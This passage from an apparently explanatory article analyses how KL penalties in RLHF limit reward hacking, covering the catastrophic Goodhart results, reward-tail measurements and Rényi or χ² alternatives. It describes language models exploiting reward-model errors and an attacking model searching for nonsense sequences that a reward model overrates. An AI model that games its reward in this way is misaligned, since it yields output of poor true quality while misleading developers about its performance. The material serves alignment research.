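The proof uses exponential tilting. The KL divergence of *P* from the tilted version of *Q* equals KL(P‖Q) − λE_P[X] + log E_Q[e^(λX)]. Since a KL divergence is never negative, rearranging gives the inequality.

If *X* is normal under *Q* with standard deviation σ, then with the best λ the inequality shows that the mean can rise by at most σ√(2 KL). A divergence of 0.5 nats therefore allows a rise of at most one standard deviation. Raising the mean total of the 100 normal terms to 50 requires a divergence of at least 12.5 nats, which is also the exponent in the Chernoff bound. If *X* is heavy-tailed, the right-hand side is infinite for every positive λ, so the inequality gives no bound on the mean.

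Even for light tails, this protects averages much better than it protects rare events. A divergence of only 0.1 nats can raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion output to about 0.7%, if the new distribution differs only in making that output more likely. An attacker who searches for the right input, as in adversarial examples that line up many small changes, need not stay within any such limit.

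### Optimising a flawed reward

Training changes a model's output distribution. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgments of replies and then train the language model to score highly on it. Because the reward model makes errors, a common method subtracts from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the original model. Developers hope that a model that stays close to the original cannot exploit those errors much.

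*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when this hope is justified. (Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) The paper writes the reward as U = V + X, where *V* is the reply's true quality and *X* is the error.

Their first theorem shows that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. The new distribution raises the probability of exceeding a high level *t* to c/t, which adds at least about *c* to the mean. The divergence is roughly (c/t) × log[(c/t) / P(X > t)]. For heavy tails, −log P(X > t) grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks to zero as *t* grows.

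For example, let P(X > t) = t⁻³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the construction raises the probability of exceeding t from 10⁻⁹ to 1%. The mean rises by about 15, and the divergence is 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the mean still rises by about 15, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the same construction raises the mean by about 10 and has a divergence of about 10 nats, however large t is.

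Kwa and colleagues extend this to language models, whose reward depends only on the finished text. If the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, some model has an arbitrarily high average reward and almost no divergence from the original. If the true quality is light-tailed, so small a divergence cannot raise its average much, so almost all the extra reward is error. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. If error and quality are instead both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the quality of the best-scoring model grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

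They obtain similar results when they keep only replies whose reward exceeds a high threshold. If quality and error are independent and normal, with variances 1 and 4, quality supplies about a fifth of a very high reward, so stricter selection keeps improving the replies. If the error is instead subexponential in the heavy-tailed sense, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, a very high reward comes from one big jump in the error. The average quality of the selected replies then returns to that of the original model as the threshold rises.

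### Are reward errors heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues could not observe the errors, so they measured the rewards instead. They gave 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens to a reward model based on Pythia 1.4B, and the rewards looked roughly normally distributed. The rewards that a larger reward model, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat also looked roughly normal. Starling's rewards for random sequences were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

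In a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards, the best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for texts from the original model, Llama 7B-chat. The original model would write that sequence with a probability of about e^(−1,340). A model that produced it 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward while diverging from the original by 13.35 nats. With the same divergence, a model could always give a reply from the original's top one in 630,000 by reward. Exploiting one extreme reply is therefore a very poor way for these models to raise average reward.

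The evidence covers two reward models and a limited search. Rewards over a finite set of texts are bounded, so Kwa and colleagues treat a distribution as heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed one describes it well over its range. The reward models they measured seem light-tailed, and they note that their results therefore do not explain earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues, in which harder optimisation eventually lowered true quality. Quality probably fell in those experiments because error and quality are not independent.

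In one example, quality is standard normal, and the error is normal with variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed at every level of quality, yet almost every very high reward comes from a reply of middling quality with a large error, so selecting for higher reward soon stops improving quality.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) reached a similar conclusion by studying the correlation between a measure and its goal among the top scorers. When the overall correlation is 0.99 and errors are normal, the measure remains informative until selection narrows to roughly the top 2 in 10¹¹, but with power-law errors, the paper warns that selecting fewer than the top 14% can already be counterproductive. If the error's tail is heaviest where the goal is worst, selection can make the goal arbitrarily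 bad.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that goal and error are independent. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, selection keeps improving the goal whatever their correlation. In their heavy-tailed example, low values of the goal make large errors more likely, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. Surprisingly, this happens faster when the error's power-law tail is lighter, so the tail alone does not determine the outcome.

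### A stronger penalty

If KL divergence charges too little for rare extreme replies, one remedy is a divergence that charges more. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, use the Rényi divergence of order α above 1:

D_α(P‖Q) = log E_Q[(P/Q)^α] / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence raises the probability ratio to a power, which gives large ratios more weight. In the example with t = 1,000, the KL divergence is 0.15 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 11.5. At t = 1,000,000, the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 while the Rényi divergence rises to about 18.

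Zhang and colleagues prove that bounding the Rényi divergence also bounds the rise in average reward when the reward has a Weibull-type tail, including heavy tails with β below 1. The bound on the rise grows like the divergence to the power 1/β, so heavier tails allow larger rises. The theorem limits how far the measured reward can inflate, but it does not ensure that true quality improves.

They tested the idea by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model against a small reward model and scoring the results with a stronger one. Because open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, they created heavy tails by raising each reward's absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. With a KL penalty, scores from the stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the trained model moved further from the original. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the scores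 rose and then usually levelled off.

In another experiment, the team trained an attacking model to find token sequences that a reward model overrates, including nonsense. Under the KL penalty, the rewards developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a separate reward model's scores eventually fell while the attacked model's kept rising. This suggests that optimisation can find extreme errors that ordinary sampling misses, a possibility Kwa and colleagues had said they could not rule out. However, a tail heavier than normal may still be light. An exponential tail, for example, would show the same kind of excess.

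Other work also favours stronger penalties. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties in five environments and found that χ² divergence, which is closely related to the Rényi divergence of order 2, often prevented reward hacking better than KL. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls any KL limit a "last-resort hedge" because it restricts how far a model can follow a flawed reward but doesn't correct the reward. It also notes that some recent large-scale training runs omit the KL penalty altogether. Training without the penalty doesn't enforce the closeness to the original model that some guarantees depend on.

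Developers can also bound the reward, which rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. But Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping can introduce its own error. For instance, a trading system with clipped rewards would be penalized no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.
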